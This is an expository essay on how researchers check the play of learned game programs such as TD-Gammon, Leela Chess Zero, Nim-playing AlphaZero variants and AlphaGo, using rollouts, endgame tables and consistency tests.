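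After 200,000 games of self-play, a network with 40 hidden units and no built-in backgammon knowledge won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program. The best network of the same design trained on experts' choices won 59.4%. Each test used 10,000 games, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Boyan (1992) implemented the method separately for a thesis and confirmed Tesauro's results. Tesauro then added hand-designed features, such as measures of a blockade's strength, and the resulting networks became the basis of TD-Gammon. The matches against leading human players were much shorter than these tests.

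| Version | Games | Net points | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Version 2.0 had trained for longer and looked one move further ahead. The scores suggest steady improvement, but they are very noisy. Every game changes the score by at least one point, so the standard deviation of a single result is about one point or more, and the standard error of a 40-game average is at least 0.16 points. Versions 1.0 and 2.1 differ by 0.23 points per game, which is only about one standard error of the difference even if the standard deviation is as low as one point. In the 40-game session, the former world champion Bill Robertie trailed until the last game and finished one point ahead.

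Robertie judged that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best players. Forty games were too few to establish this, and his assessment also drew on the quality of the program's moves.

### Absolute and relative error

Tesauro found that the network's equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Tesauro and Galperin report in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* that the best moves in a position often differ by only about a hundredth of a point. The network played at master level, even though errors ten times as large as these differences should have made it useless for choosing moves.

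Tesauro's explanation depends on the difference between absolute error, which is the distance between an estimate and the true equity, and relative error, which is the error in the difference between two estimates. The legal moves from one position lead to similar boards, and the network makes similar errors on similar boards. When the program compares two moves, the shared part of the error cancels.

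Suppose move A is truly worth 0.20 and move B 0.19. If the network underestimates both by 0.10, it scores them 0.10 and 0.09 and ranks them correctly. If it underestimates A by 0.10 but B by only 0.08, it scores them 0.10 and 0.11, and the 0.02 difference between the errors makes it pick the wrong move.

The errors must therefore be almost identical when the moves are close. If each error is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.10 and their correlation is r, the error in the difference has standard deviation 0.10 × √(2(1 − r)). For two moves that truly differ by 0.01, this gives the following results.

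| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of relative error | Better move ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 76% |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 99% |

Dahl gives an example from one of his own games, in which he made the worse of two plays. Looking one roll ahead, JellyFish valued the plays at +0.003 and −0.084. Playing each position out 5,184 times gave −0.077 and −0.194. Judged against these rollouts, the quick estimates were too high by 0.080 and 0.110, but the difference between them was wrong by only 0.030. That error did not change the ranking because the rollout values were 0.117 apart. If they had been 0.02 apart, an error of the same size could have reversed the ranking.

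Errors also fail to cancel when two moves lead to different kinds of position. JellyFish systematically undervalued some deep backgames, in which a player who is far behind keeps checkers in the opponent's home area and waits for a chance to hit. If a backgame is worth 0.20 points but the program values it at 0.10, the program will choose a simple race that it correctly values at 0.15 and lose 0.05 points.

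Errors in estimated equity do not cancel in doubling decisions, because the program compares a single equity with a fixed threshold. A player who declines a double loses one point. Accepting means playing for twice the stakes so, ignoring later doubles, a player should accept if the equity is above −0.5. If the true equity is −0.55 and the program estimates −0.45, it accepts and loses 1.10 points on average instead of one. The same error might not have affected its choice of moves. According to *the neural net backgammon programs*, a web page last updated in 2001, the expert Kit Woolsey confirmed that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon.

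TD-Gammon chose moves well even though its estimates of the absolute value of positions were inaccurate enough to suggest a poor player. Those inaccuracies did harm its doubling decisions, which a test of move choices alone would have missed.

### Three ways to check the play

Tesauro describes three ways to assess a backgammon program, two of which involve playing it against an opponent. Games against a benchmark program can run into the thousands and give accurate statistics, but the score is hard to translate into human terms and measures success against only one opponent. Human masters provide a more familiar standard and can comment on individual moves, but they usually play only a few dozen games, and their comments are partly subjective and may be wrong.

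The remaining method is the rollout. The tester sets up the position after each candidate move, has a program play it to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls, and compares the average scores. Unlike the result of one game, a rollout can assess a single decision.

A rollout needs many trials to be precise. Dahl explains that if each side is equally likely to win a race, the standard error after 100 games is 0.1 points, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 games. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that a typical decision needed 10,000 or more trials for each candidate move, and hundreds of thousands in all if the program tested every legal move. Dropping moves that were clearly worse, or too close to the best one to matter, reduced the total to several tens of thousands.

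More trials reduce only the error due to dice. If the program misplays a position in every trial, the average will approach the wrong value. Tesauro thought this was not a major concern in practice. Experts had found that rollouts by even an intermediate-level program usually compared moves reliably in ordinary positions without too much contact between the two sides. They trusted these rollouts less for doubling decisions.

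### Rollouts by the program under test

A TD-Gammon rollout of a TD-Gammon move is only partly independent evidence of the move's quality. The rollout uses new dice rolls, and the rules determine who wins each game, but the network that chose the original move also chooses every later move for both sides. Zare, a backgammon analyst, wrote in an online discussion that rollouts show "how the bot plays against itself", not what perfect play would produce.

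Suppose the true equities are 0.10 for a simple race and 0.15 for a backgame, but the program defends backgames badly and loses 0.10 through later mistakes. Its rollout estimates will approach 0.10 for the race and 0.05 for the backgame, which supports its mistaken preference for the race. Running a million trials instead of a thousand would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error. *The neural net backgammon programs* speculates that training might produce such preferences. A network that plays one type of position better would win it more often in self-play, value it more highly and so choose it more often.

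Rollouts can still expose errors in the program's evaluation. In several positions from Kit Woolsey's 2001 match game in *A Whopper of a Game*, rollouts by Snowie, another neural-network program, disagreed sharply with its direct evaluation, which would have led it to make serious mistakes. A rollout can show that a program's estimate is inconsistent with the results of its own play, but it cannot reliably reveal mistakes the program makes throughout that play.

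TD-Gammon's best-known effect on human play came from a rollout. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving one checker from space 6 to space 5 and risking a hit. A 1992 article by Robertie included a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured moving a back checker from 24 to 23. A few top players tried this "splitting" play and had some notable successes, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. These results came from human games, so they did not depend on how TD-Gammon would play the rest of the game. But the players knew what the program recommended, and a few tournament wins were not enough to measure a small difference between two opening moves.

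The article *Snowie 4* reports that Snowie 4, a later program, favoured the slot for an opening 2-1 in almost every situation, although no rollouts by the earlier leading programs had done so. It links the change to better handling of backgames and positions in which both sides have long blockades. The earlier programs could have agreed on splitting because they misplayed the same later positions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for splitting, though Snowie 4's preference does not settle which opening is better.

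A play by Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, in the 1988 World Cup final provides similar evidence. He rolled 4-4, hit an enemy checker, and moved two checkers from space 11 to 7. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's choice included the same hit but moved two back checkers from 21 to 17 instead, and its rollout rated this play better by nearly a tenth of a point. Human experts had thought that the spaces Sylvester held, 21 and 7, were better than the alternatives, 17 and 11.

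A difference that large is unlikely to come from the luck of the dice in an extensive rollout, and the two boards are similar enough for some errors to cancel. But the result would also favour TD-Gammon's move if the program handled checkers on 17 better than checkers on 21. Tesauro reports that most experts accepted the program's choice because they considered its rollouts the most reliable method available. A rollout by a stronger program, or one with different weaknesses, would be a more independent check. *Wiggins’s Boards, Blots, and Double Shots* describes a case in which a reviewer ran a book's positions through eXtreme Gammon, a later program, and found several notable disagreements with JellyFish, three of them especially dramatic.

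### Choosing moves by rollout

Tesauro and Galperin used rollouts to choose moves during play. They rolled out the candidate moves of an existing program, called the base player, and selected the one with the best average result. They reported that this cut the base player's error rate, in the best cases by a factor of five or more. To measure the errors, they used TD-Gammon 2.1 to roll out every legal play in about 800 test positions, then calculated how much equity each player's choices lost.

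| Base player | Loss per move without rollouts | Loss per move with rollouts | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Best network without hidden units | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

The two larger networks were too slow to play every trial to the end, so Tesauro and Galperin stopped these networks' trials after a few moves and used the network's estimate of the position reached. A truncated rollout like this is faster and less noisy, but any bias in the estimate carries over to the result.

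Only TD-Gammon exceeded a factor of five, and its own rollouts had supplied the correct answers for the test. Tesauro and Galperin said that this result should make readers "somewhat suspicious". The next best factor, 4.8, came from a smaller network that was not tested against its own rollouts, although it had the same input features and the same kind of self-play training as TD-Gammon.

Full games provide better evidence about the simple networks. The best of them lost 0.32 points per game to TD-Gammon's basic level without rollouts and won 0.04 points per game with them. The other two improved from −0.52 to −0.01 and from −0.65 to −0.02. These results came from thousands of games scored by the rules, so errors in TD-Gammon's grades could not have produced the gains. The players also ranked in the same order as on the 800 test positions. This agreement supports the grading method for players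 near TD-Gammon's basic level, but does not establish that the method can measure losses as small as 0.002.

Theory also gives a reason to expect improvement. A rollout estimates the value of making one move and then following the base player's policy. If the estimates are exact, always choosing the move with the highest estimated value gives a policy at least as good as the base player's, even if the base player is poor. The theory does not predict the size of the gain or guarantee near-perfect play. Random play with rollouts still lost 0.131 points per move, far more than the simple networks lost without rollouts.

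### Dice, self-play and the credit for learning

If a program always plays its highest-rated move in a game without chance, it repeats the same game against itself until its weights change. Even then, it may explore only a narrow range of positions. It could then learn a bad strategy whose predictions match the results of its own games. Tesauro noted that researchers had found such problems in checkers, where Samuel's learning was unstable, and in Go. Self-play later left blind spots in even very strong Go programs.

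Because of the dice, the first four rolls of a backgammon game can come out in well over 100,000 ways, so even a program that never experiments will meet many different positions. Dice also help end the random games of early training, which gives the network results to learn from. Small changes in a position usually cause small changes in the chance of winning, and a network can learn such a smooth function more easily than one that jumps between win, loss and draw.

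Even with dice, self-play rarely reaches positions that the program avoids, which may include deep backgames. A player quoted in a forum exchange involving Epstein and Grunty (2012) claimed that even full rollouts by eXtreme Gammon 2 went wrong in some extreme backgames. The claim needs caution because another player asked for example positions, but it describes the kind of error that dice alone would not remove.

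In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) asked how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to temporal-difference learning. They trained a network with 3,980 weights, all initially zero, by hill-climbing, a much simpler method. At each step, they added random noise to the weights and played the altered network against the current one. If the altered network won enough games, they moved the current weights 5% of the way towards the altered ones. The networks played pairs of games with the same dice and the sides reversed, which reduced the effect of luck.

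After 100,000 steps, Pollack and Blair's network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences. Their best later result was about 45%. But success depended on the schedule of rules for accepting a new network, which they had chosen while watching the first run. When they repeated the procedure ten times with the same schedule, only one network was competitive. When they instead adjusted the schedule according to how often challengers were winning, all ten were competitive.

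Pollack and Blair credited much of TD-Gammon's success to self-play and to backgammon itself. Self-play supplies an opponent of suitable strength, and in their experiments it worked better than training against any of three fixed opponents. Backgammon also allows frequent reversals. In games between copies of their network, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% while the two sides were in contact, so a bad early move rarely made the rest of the game useless for learning. They argued that these features also made it harder for a self-playing program to settle into cooperating, for example by taking turns to lose.

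Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, called temporal-difference learning "non-essential" to the program's success. This claim depended on their belief that hill-climbing had approximately matched Tesauro's early networks, but nobody had tested those networks against Pubeval. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, ran the test with a network of similar design, which won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated the difference between this network and the hill-climbing one at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one.

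Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear function, a weighted sum like the one Samuel eventually abandoned. When he repeated the experiment, his best network won 41% of its games, and its weights had stayed so small that it was effectively linear. He had seen that networks trained by temporal-difference learning also learned simple linear ideas first, such as avoiding exposed checkers, before they learned how the importance of those ideas depended on context. At the linear stage, they already played better than a typical human beginner.

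The results support Pollack and Blair's claim that backgammon and self-play can take even a weak learning method surprisingly far, but they do not support crediting those conditions with everything TD-Gammon learned. The comparison also does not prove that only temporal-difference learning could have gone further, since *GP-Gammon* (2005) reports an evolved program that won 58% of 1,000 games against Pubeval. Pollack and Blair's recommendation to try the weakest plausible algorithm on the same task before crediting a more elaborate one with the result still applies.

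### Weak spots in the endgame

Tesauro's early networks played worse late in the game than near the start. This was surprising because late predictions are made fewer moves before the result used to correct them. Robertie found minor technical errors in the endgames of version 2.1. Woolsey, who considered its positional judgement much better than his own, found weaknesses in building a home board without opposition and in bringing checkers home past a space held by the opponent.

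In these positions, a player can often calculate the relevant probabilities, such as the chance of having to leave a checker exposed, but the network only estimated them. It evaluated complicated positions well but made technical errors in simpler ones. These errors were usually small because the plausible moves were close in value, and Tesauro expected a deeper search to eliminate many of them.

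Tesauro's early benchmark tests had partly hidden the problem. Once the two sides had passed each other and the game became a race, Gammontool played both sides, so the network could not lose games through poor racing. In his 1998 tests against Pubeval, the network with 20 hidden units won 57.1% of games when Pubeval played the races for both sides, and 55.7% when the network had to finish its own games.

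## Chess, checkers and Nim: comparison with perfect play

A rollout's score can include the mistakes of the program that plays it out. In parts of chess and checkers, and in all of the simpler game Nim, researchers can avoid these mistakes by working out the result under perfect play and checking a learned evaluation against it.

### Endgame tables

An endgame table lists every position that a given set of pieces can form and the result of each if neither side makes a mistake. Programmers build it by working backwards from finished positions. Nim is simple enough to show how this works. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For two heaps of at most two counters each, these are the results for the player about to move:

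| First heap | Second heap: 0 | Second heap: 1 | Second heap: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loss | win | win |
| 1 | win | loss | win |
| 2 | win | win | loss |

If both heaps are empty, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. If only one heap remains, the player can take all of it and win. With one counter in each heap, the player must leave a single counter for the opponent, and so loses. With heaps of two and one, the player can win by leaving one counter in each. With two counters in each heap, every move gives the opponent a winning position.

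For chess, a program lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, with either side to move, and then works as follows.

1. It marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move and each stalemate as drawn.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
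4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds no new marks. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win.

A capture or pawn promotion leads into another table, which the programmer has to build first. The Lichess post *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free tables for seven pieces, counting the kings. Listing every case also works for a reward model if each reply is a single token, while systems with continuous states need a different kind of proof.

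### What the 2007 proof established about checkers

A game can be solved at three levels. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, but no strategy for achieving it. A weak solution adds the strategy. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers. They proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, and their program can get at least a draw with either colour against any opponent. They strongly solved only the positions with ten pieces or fewer, for which they had built tables.

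A forward search connected the opening to these tables. Forced captures helped because they soon reduce most games to ten pieces. The search also did not need an exact result for every move. For example, White has seven replies to one of Black's opening moves. The search proved that one reply leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw. White's best result is therefore a draw, so the search did not have to determine whether Black wins after any of the six. With such shortcuts, the proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings and covered about 10^14 positions, or one in five million of all positions in the game.

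The search used the evaluation function of Chinook, Schaeffer's checkers program, to choose which positions to examine. It began by treating every score above a threshold as a win and every score below the corresponding negative threshold as a loss. After completing a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and started again, until only proven results counted. A bad score could therefore waste computing time but not make the final proof wrong.

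A programming error or a corrupted file could have introduced a wrong result into the checkers proof. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results, ran consistency checks, and had some of the computations verified independently. They also argued that one wrong result 40 moves into the game was extremely unlikely to change the value of the starting position.

The proof doesn't provide perfect play in every situation, because it may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. The tables also record only the result of each position, not how many moves it takes to reach that result. In one ten-piece position the forced win takes 279 moves, counting each side's moves separately. A program that knew only which positions were won could keep moving from one to another without finishing the game, as Samuel's program did with two kings against one.

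### Leela Chess Zero against the tables

Chess has not been solved, but its endgame tables can be used to test programs that learned to play it. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Like KataGo, it searches with a policy head and a value head. In each step of the search, called a simulation, it scores a new position and averages that score into the values of the positions that led to it.

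Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela on nine types of three- and four-piece endgame. They used all 20.7 million distinct legal positions in which the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it gave up a win or turned a draw into a loss. They compared a weak network from early in training with a much stronger one from later in the same series, and tested both the policy head's first choice alone and the choice after a search of 400 simulations.

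| Endgame, each side also having a king | Positions | Mistakes: weak network alone | Strong network alone | Strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, rook or pawn against nothing | 54,031 | 568 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |
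| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Total | 20,687,264 | 2,062,448 | 47,586 | 714 |

The weak network alone made mistakes in 10% of the positions and the strong one in 0.23%. Search reduced these rates to 0.83% and 0.0035%. The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or one in about 29,000 positions. Because the test covered every position, this figure has no sampling error. A random sample of 10,000 positions would have had a 71% chance of containing none of the mistakes.

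In queen against rook, the strong network without search made mistakes much more often in drawn positions than in won ones. Only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws, and it chose a losing move in about 2% of them. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by decision depth, which they defined as the number of moves to checkmate in a won position, or the longest checkmate that could follow a losing move in a drawn one. Without search, the network made more mistakes at depths that contained fewer positions. With search, it made mistakes only at the greater depths, though the error rate did not rise steadily with depth.

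A likely explanation is that the network had seen few examples of the rarer kinds of position. However, the study counted positions only in the tables and left counting those in Leela's training games for later work.

Search occasionally made the choice of move worse. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The policy head gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but the value head scored the king move higher, and the search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. From about 2,700 simulations onwards, it chose the pawn move. In another position, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to overcome the value head's error.

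A program could also shuffle its pieces in a won position without making a mistake by this measure, since every move keeps the win. Haque and colleagues did not determine how often Leela would shuffle long enough to turn a win into a draw under the rule that allows one after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

### Nim and the difficulty of parity

For Nim, a short formula replaces the table. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of ones. Otherwise, that player can force a win. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The middle column has only one 1, so the player to move can force a win.

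```
             fours  twos  units
heap of 3      0      1     1
heap of 4      1      0     0
heap of 5      1      0     1
ones           2      1     2
```

The twos column is odd, so the player to move can win. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. Any reply changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make the columns even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

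Parity, which is whether a number is odd or even, is hard to learn from examples. Suppose there are three heaps, each holding one counter or none. The player to move wins if the number of counters is odd, which is true of four of the eight possible positions. Two of the four positions with a counter in the first heap are wins, and so are two of the four without one. Knowing the contents of any two heaps still leaves a win and a loss equally likely. Samuel's method of correlating terms with results would therefore find no correlation for any one heap or pair of heaps. Neural networks have a similar difficulty, because training makes small corrections and a partly correct rule for parity may predict no better than a guess.

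In chess, someone who sees only part of the board can usually still make a useful guess about who is winning, as Zhou and Riis (2022) point out in *Impartial Games*. They trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added heaps of 11 and 13. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available. By a standard theorem, every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, provided that the last player to move wins.

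Zhou and Riis checked the value network against the formula, using every position on the smallest board and 10,000 random positions on each of the others. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to all positions on each board.

| Heaps | Positions | Value network correct | Correct if it always predicted a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
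| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Accuracy fell sharply as the board grew, and even the 90% on five heaps only matches what a network would score by always predicting a win. The training games probably explain why the larger networks did worse than this rule. Players alternate, so the eventual loser is to move in about half the positions in a game. Positions lost for the player to move were therefore common in training, although they make up only 6% of all seven-heap positions.

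The policy network gives clearer evidence. In Nim with five heaps, it found winning moves much more often than random choice, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than random. Yet the programs could improve against earlier versions of themselves. Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best result from the standard starting position, and an "expert" if it finds the best move in every position. A champion need not be an expert, because it can steer the game towards positions it knows.

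In five-heap Nim, the policy network was almost equally confident in a winning move and a losing one. On the starting board, it gave 97.9% probability to taking the whole heap of 9, which wins. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of 9, which loses. Only taking seven wins. The search then ran more than four million simulations, over 1,000 for every position in the game, but judging by the reported percentage, it tried the winning move only about nine times.

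Two more experiments tested whether parity was the cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position. On five heaps, the table found the best move about twice as often as the policy network, although its value estimates were no better. In the second, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy in this game is always to take one counter, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

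These results support the parity explanation, but the second game was also simpler in another way, because one simple rule works in every position. The experiments also used one type of network and small searches, with 50 to 100 simulations per move in training. Zhou and Riis do not claim to have proved that every AlphaZero-style program must fail at Nim. Leela, a far larger program, had some trouble with a chess position built to imitate Nim. Its policy head gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4%, but a search of only a few positions found the right move.

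### Looking for contradictions

No table or formula gives the true value of a typical chess middlegame position, and the best programs are stronger than any person who might judge them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a test that does not require the right answer. The tester finds inputs whose true values must be related in a known way, then checks whether the program's scores are related in the same way. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

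Suppose two positions must have the same value v, which nobody knows, and the program scores them f(x) and f(y). Then

|f(x) − v| + |f(y) − v| ≥ |f(x) − f(y)|.

At least one score is therefore wrong by half the difference or more. For example, if the two scores are 0.6 and 0.1 on Leela's scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), at least one is off by 0.25 or more, but it could be either.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela in four ways:

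- They rotated or reflected boards that had no pawns and no castling rights. Direction does not matter on such boards.
- They exchanged the two sides' positions, so that White had Black's setup and the other way round.
- They compared scores before and after a forced move, when a player has only one legal move.
- They compared scores before and after the move Leela itself recommended. If the move is best, the value should hardly change.

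The rotation test used 200,000 artificial positions, and each of the other tests used 400,000 positions from a database of games. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation.

| Test | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

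The rotation test gave Leela more chances to fail because it took the largest difference among several versions of each board. Some small differences after a recommended move are also normal, since uncertainty falls as the game nears its end. Large differences are harder to excuse. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate dropped to zero because White could force checkmate.

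Other inconsistencies may matter less to Leela's play, because an error shared by every move cancels when the program compares them, as in TD-Gammon.

Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling in the rotation test with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to how many failures an opponent could find by searching for them.

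Results for Stockfish, a chess engine with a different kind of search, suggest that some contradictions come from stopping the search early. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Méndez and colleagues found inconsistencies in Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced these inconsistencies under the original settings, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games.

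A program that fails one of these tests has made an error, but a program can pass all four and still be wrong. One that scored every position 0 would pass them all. A real program could pass by making the same mistake on both versions of a position.

Improving a program on one test may not improve it on another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for the probabilities of future events. When they prompted it to consider each event together with its opposite, large contradictions between the two probabilities fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large contradictions between answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

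### Language models as chess evaluators

In late 2025, Hu and colleagues applied similar tests to six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stockfish, which plays far better than these models, was available to check their evaluations. The researchers tested whether the models gave equivalent positions similar scores. They counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), about the value of a knight or bishop.

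On 500 pawnless positions rotated by 180 degrees, the share of consistent pairs ranged from 1.6% to 10.6%. Many failures came from misreading the board. The models declined to score rotated positions 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of these answers they described a legal position as illegal or impossible. In 818 cases they wrongly reported that one side had more than one king. They declined only 355 times on the same positions before rotation, so strange positions alone cannot explain the failures.

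Three other tests mirrored the board from left to right, swapped the colours, or described the same position in ordinary language. Depending on the model, between 13.0% and 40.9% of the pairs that received two ordinary scores were inconsistent.

The rotation results also show how an average can leave out failures. The average difference covers only pairs in which a model gave both positions an ordinary score, so it excludes pairs in which the model declined to answer or claimed a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 had the largest average, 2,531 centipawns, from 366 of the 500 pairs. DeepSeek Chat averaged 997 centipawns, but from only 32 pairs. When every pair is counted, DeepSeek Chat had the lowest share of consistent answers.

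Hu and colleagues evaluated each input only once, so some differences may be random variation between calls. In 223 of the rotated pairs, castling was allowed only in the original position. The researchers kept these pairs because Stockfish gave both versions similar scores, but the positions were not strictly equivalent. Five of the six models answered without a separate reasoning step, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

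### From checkable positions to the rest

Martin Müller of the University of Alberta writes in slides from 2024 that, in general, nobody can estimate how close these programs are to perfect play. Openings and middlegames in chess, Go and shogi are too complicated, and only certain endgames allow an exact comparison.

Leela's rate of one mistake in 29,000 therefore applies only to the endgames Haque and colleagues tested. Those positions are not a random sample of chess, so the rule of three does not extend the figure to middlegames. Leela's error rate in middlegames could be higher, because the search usually stops far short of the end of the game, and its remaining endgame mistakes came at the greater depths. The rate could also be lower in familiar middlegames if training covered them better than it covered rare endgames. The study's results do not show which effect is larger.

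The improvements from training and search are more likely to carry over from endgames to complete games than the error rate itself. Both helped wherever the endgame tests left room for improvement, and more search also reduced contradictions in Leela's evaluations of positions from complete games. But the Nim results show that a method that works on small boards may not work on larger ones. Adding two heaps made the policy network almost useless, even though the rules and the formula for perfect play stayed the same.

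Consistency tests can check positions that tables do not cover, but they give only a minimum number of errors. Running them on endgame positions with known results would make them more informative by showing how many of the program's real errors they detect. Haque and colleagues proposed part of this work, a check of Leela's decisions on symmetric endgame positions. If the tests had a high detection rate, finding no inconsistencies in the middlegame would be stronger evidence that the program makes few errors there, provided that middlegame errors are of a similar kind.

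## Go: from AlphaGo's value network to the defeats of KataGo

Middlegame positions in Go, like those in chess, cannot be checked exactly, so developers compared their programs' value functions with the results of games and tested the complete programs in matches. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human player, did extremely well on both checks. Yet by the end of 2022, researchers had trained an opponent that played at a beginner's level and beat KataGo in nearly every game.

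Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### AlphaGo's value network

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network to predict the winner from positions in human games. The nearly 30 million positions came from only about 160,000 games, so about 180 positions shared each result. Successive positions in a game differ by only one move. The network could therefore reduce its training error by recognising a game and recalling who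 had won, without learning what made a position good.

The gap between training and test errors showed that the value network was overfitting. DeepMind then had its policy network play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each.

| Source of positions | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error in test |
|---|---|---|
| Successive positions from human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
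| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The training error rose because the network could no longer memorise results so easily. The two test errors come from different kinds of game, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.234 does not measure the improvement exactly. The gap between training and test error is more informative. It almost disappeared, which means that the second network predicted the results of new games played by the same policy about as well as those of the games it had trained on. The test left out positions that this policy would not reach.

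When its search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout.

### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, and won all but the fourth. At move 78 of that game, Lee placed a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. DeepMind later said that AlphaGo's policy network had given this move a probability of about one in ten thousand.

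Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and its estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. AlphaGo eventually resigned. The network had passed its test on self-play positions, but it was badly wrong about a position that a strong human had created.

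DeepMind changed the training substantially after the match. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and did not train on human games. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value estimate, and the program used no rollouts. Search chose the moves in its training games, so the network learned to estimate value from much stronger play than the original policy network's.

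AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. By the 3/n rule, this puts its rate of losses to that opponent below about 3%. But the older program chose moves to play well, not to reach positions that AlphaGo Zero misjudged, so the match could not show how AlphaGo Zero would do against an opponent that looked for such positions.

### How KataGo's search uses its two heads

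KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, follows AlphaGo Zero's general method. Besides its policy and value heads, the network has extra heads that predict such things as who will own each point at the end of the game. The extra heads speed up training but do not affect the choice of moves. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked had trained on about 57 million games, using the equivalent of at least 15,881 days of work by one V100 graphics processor.

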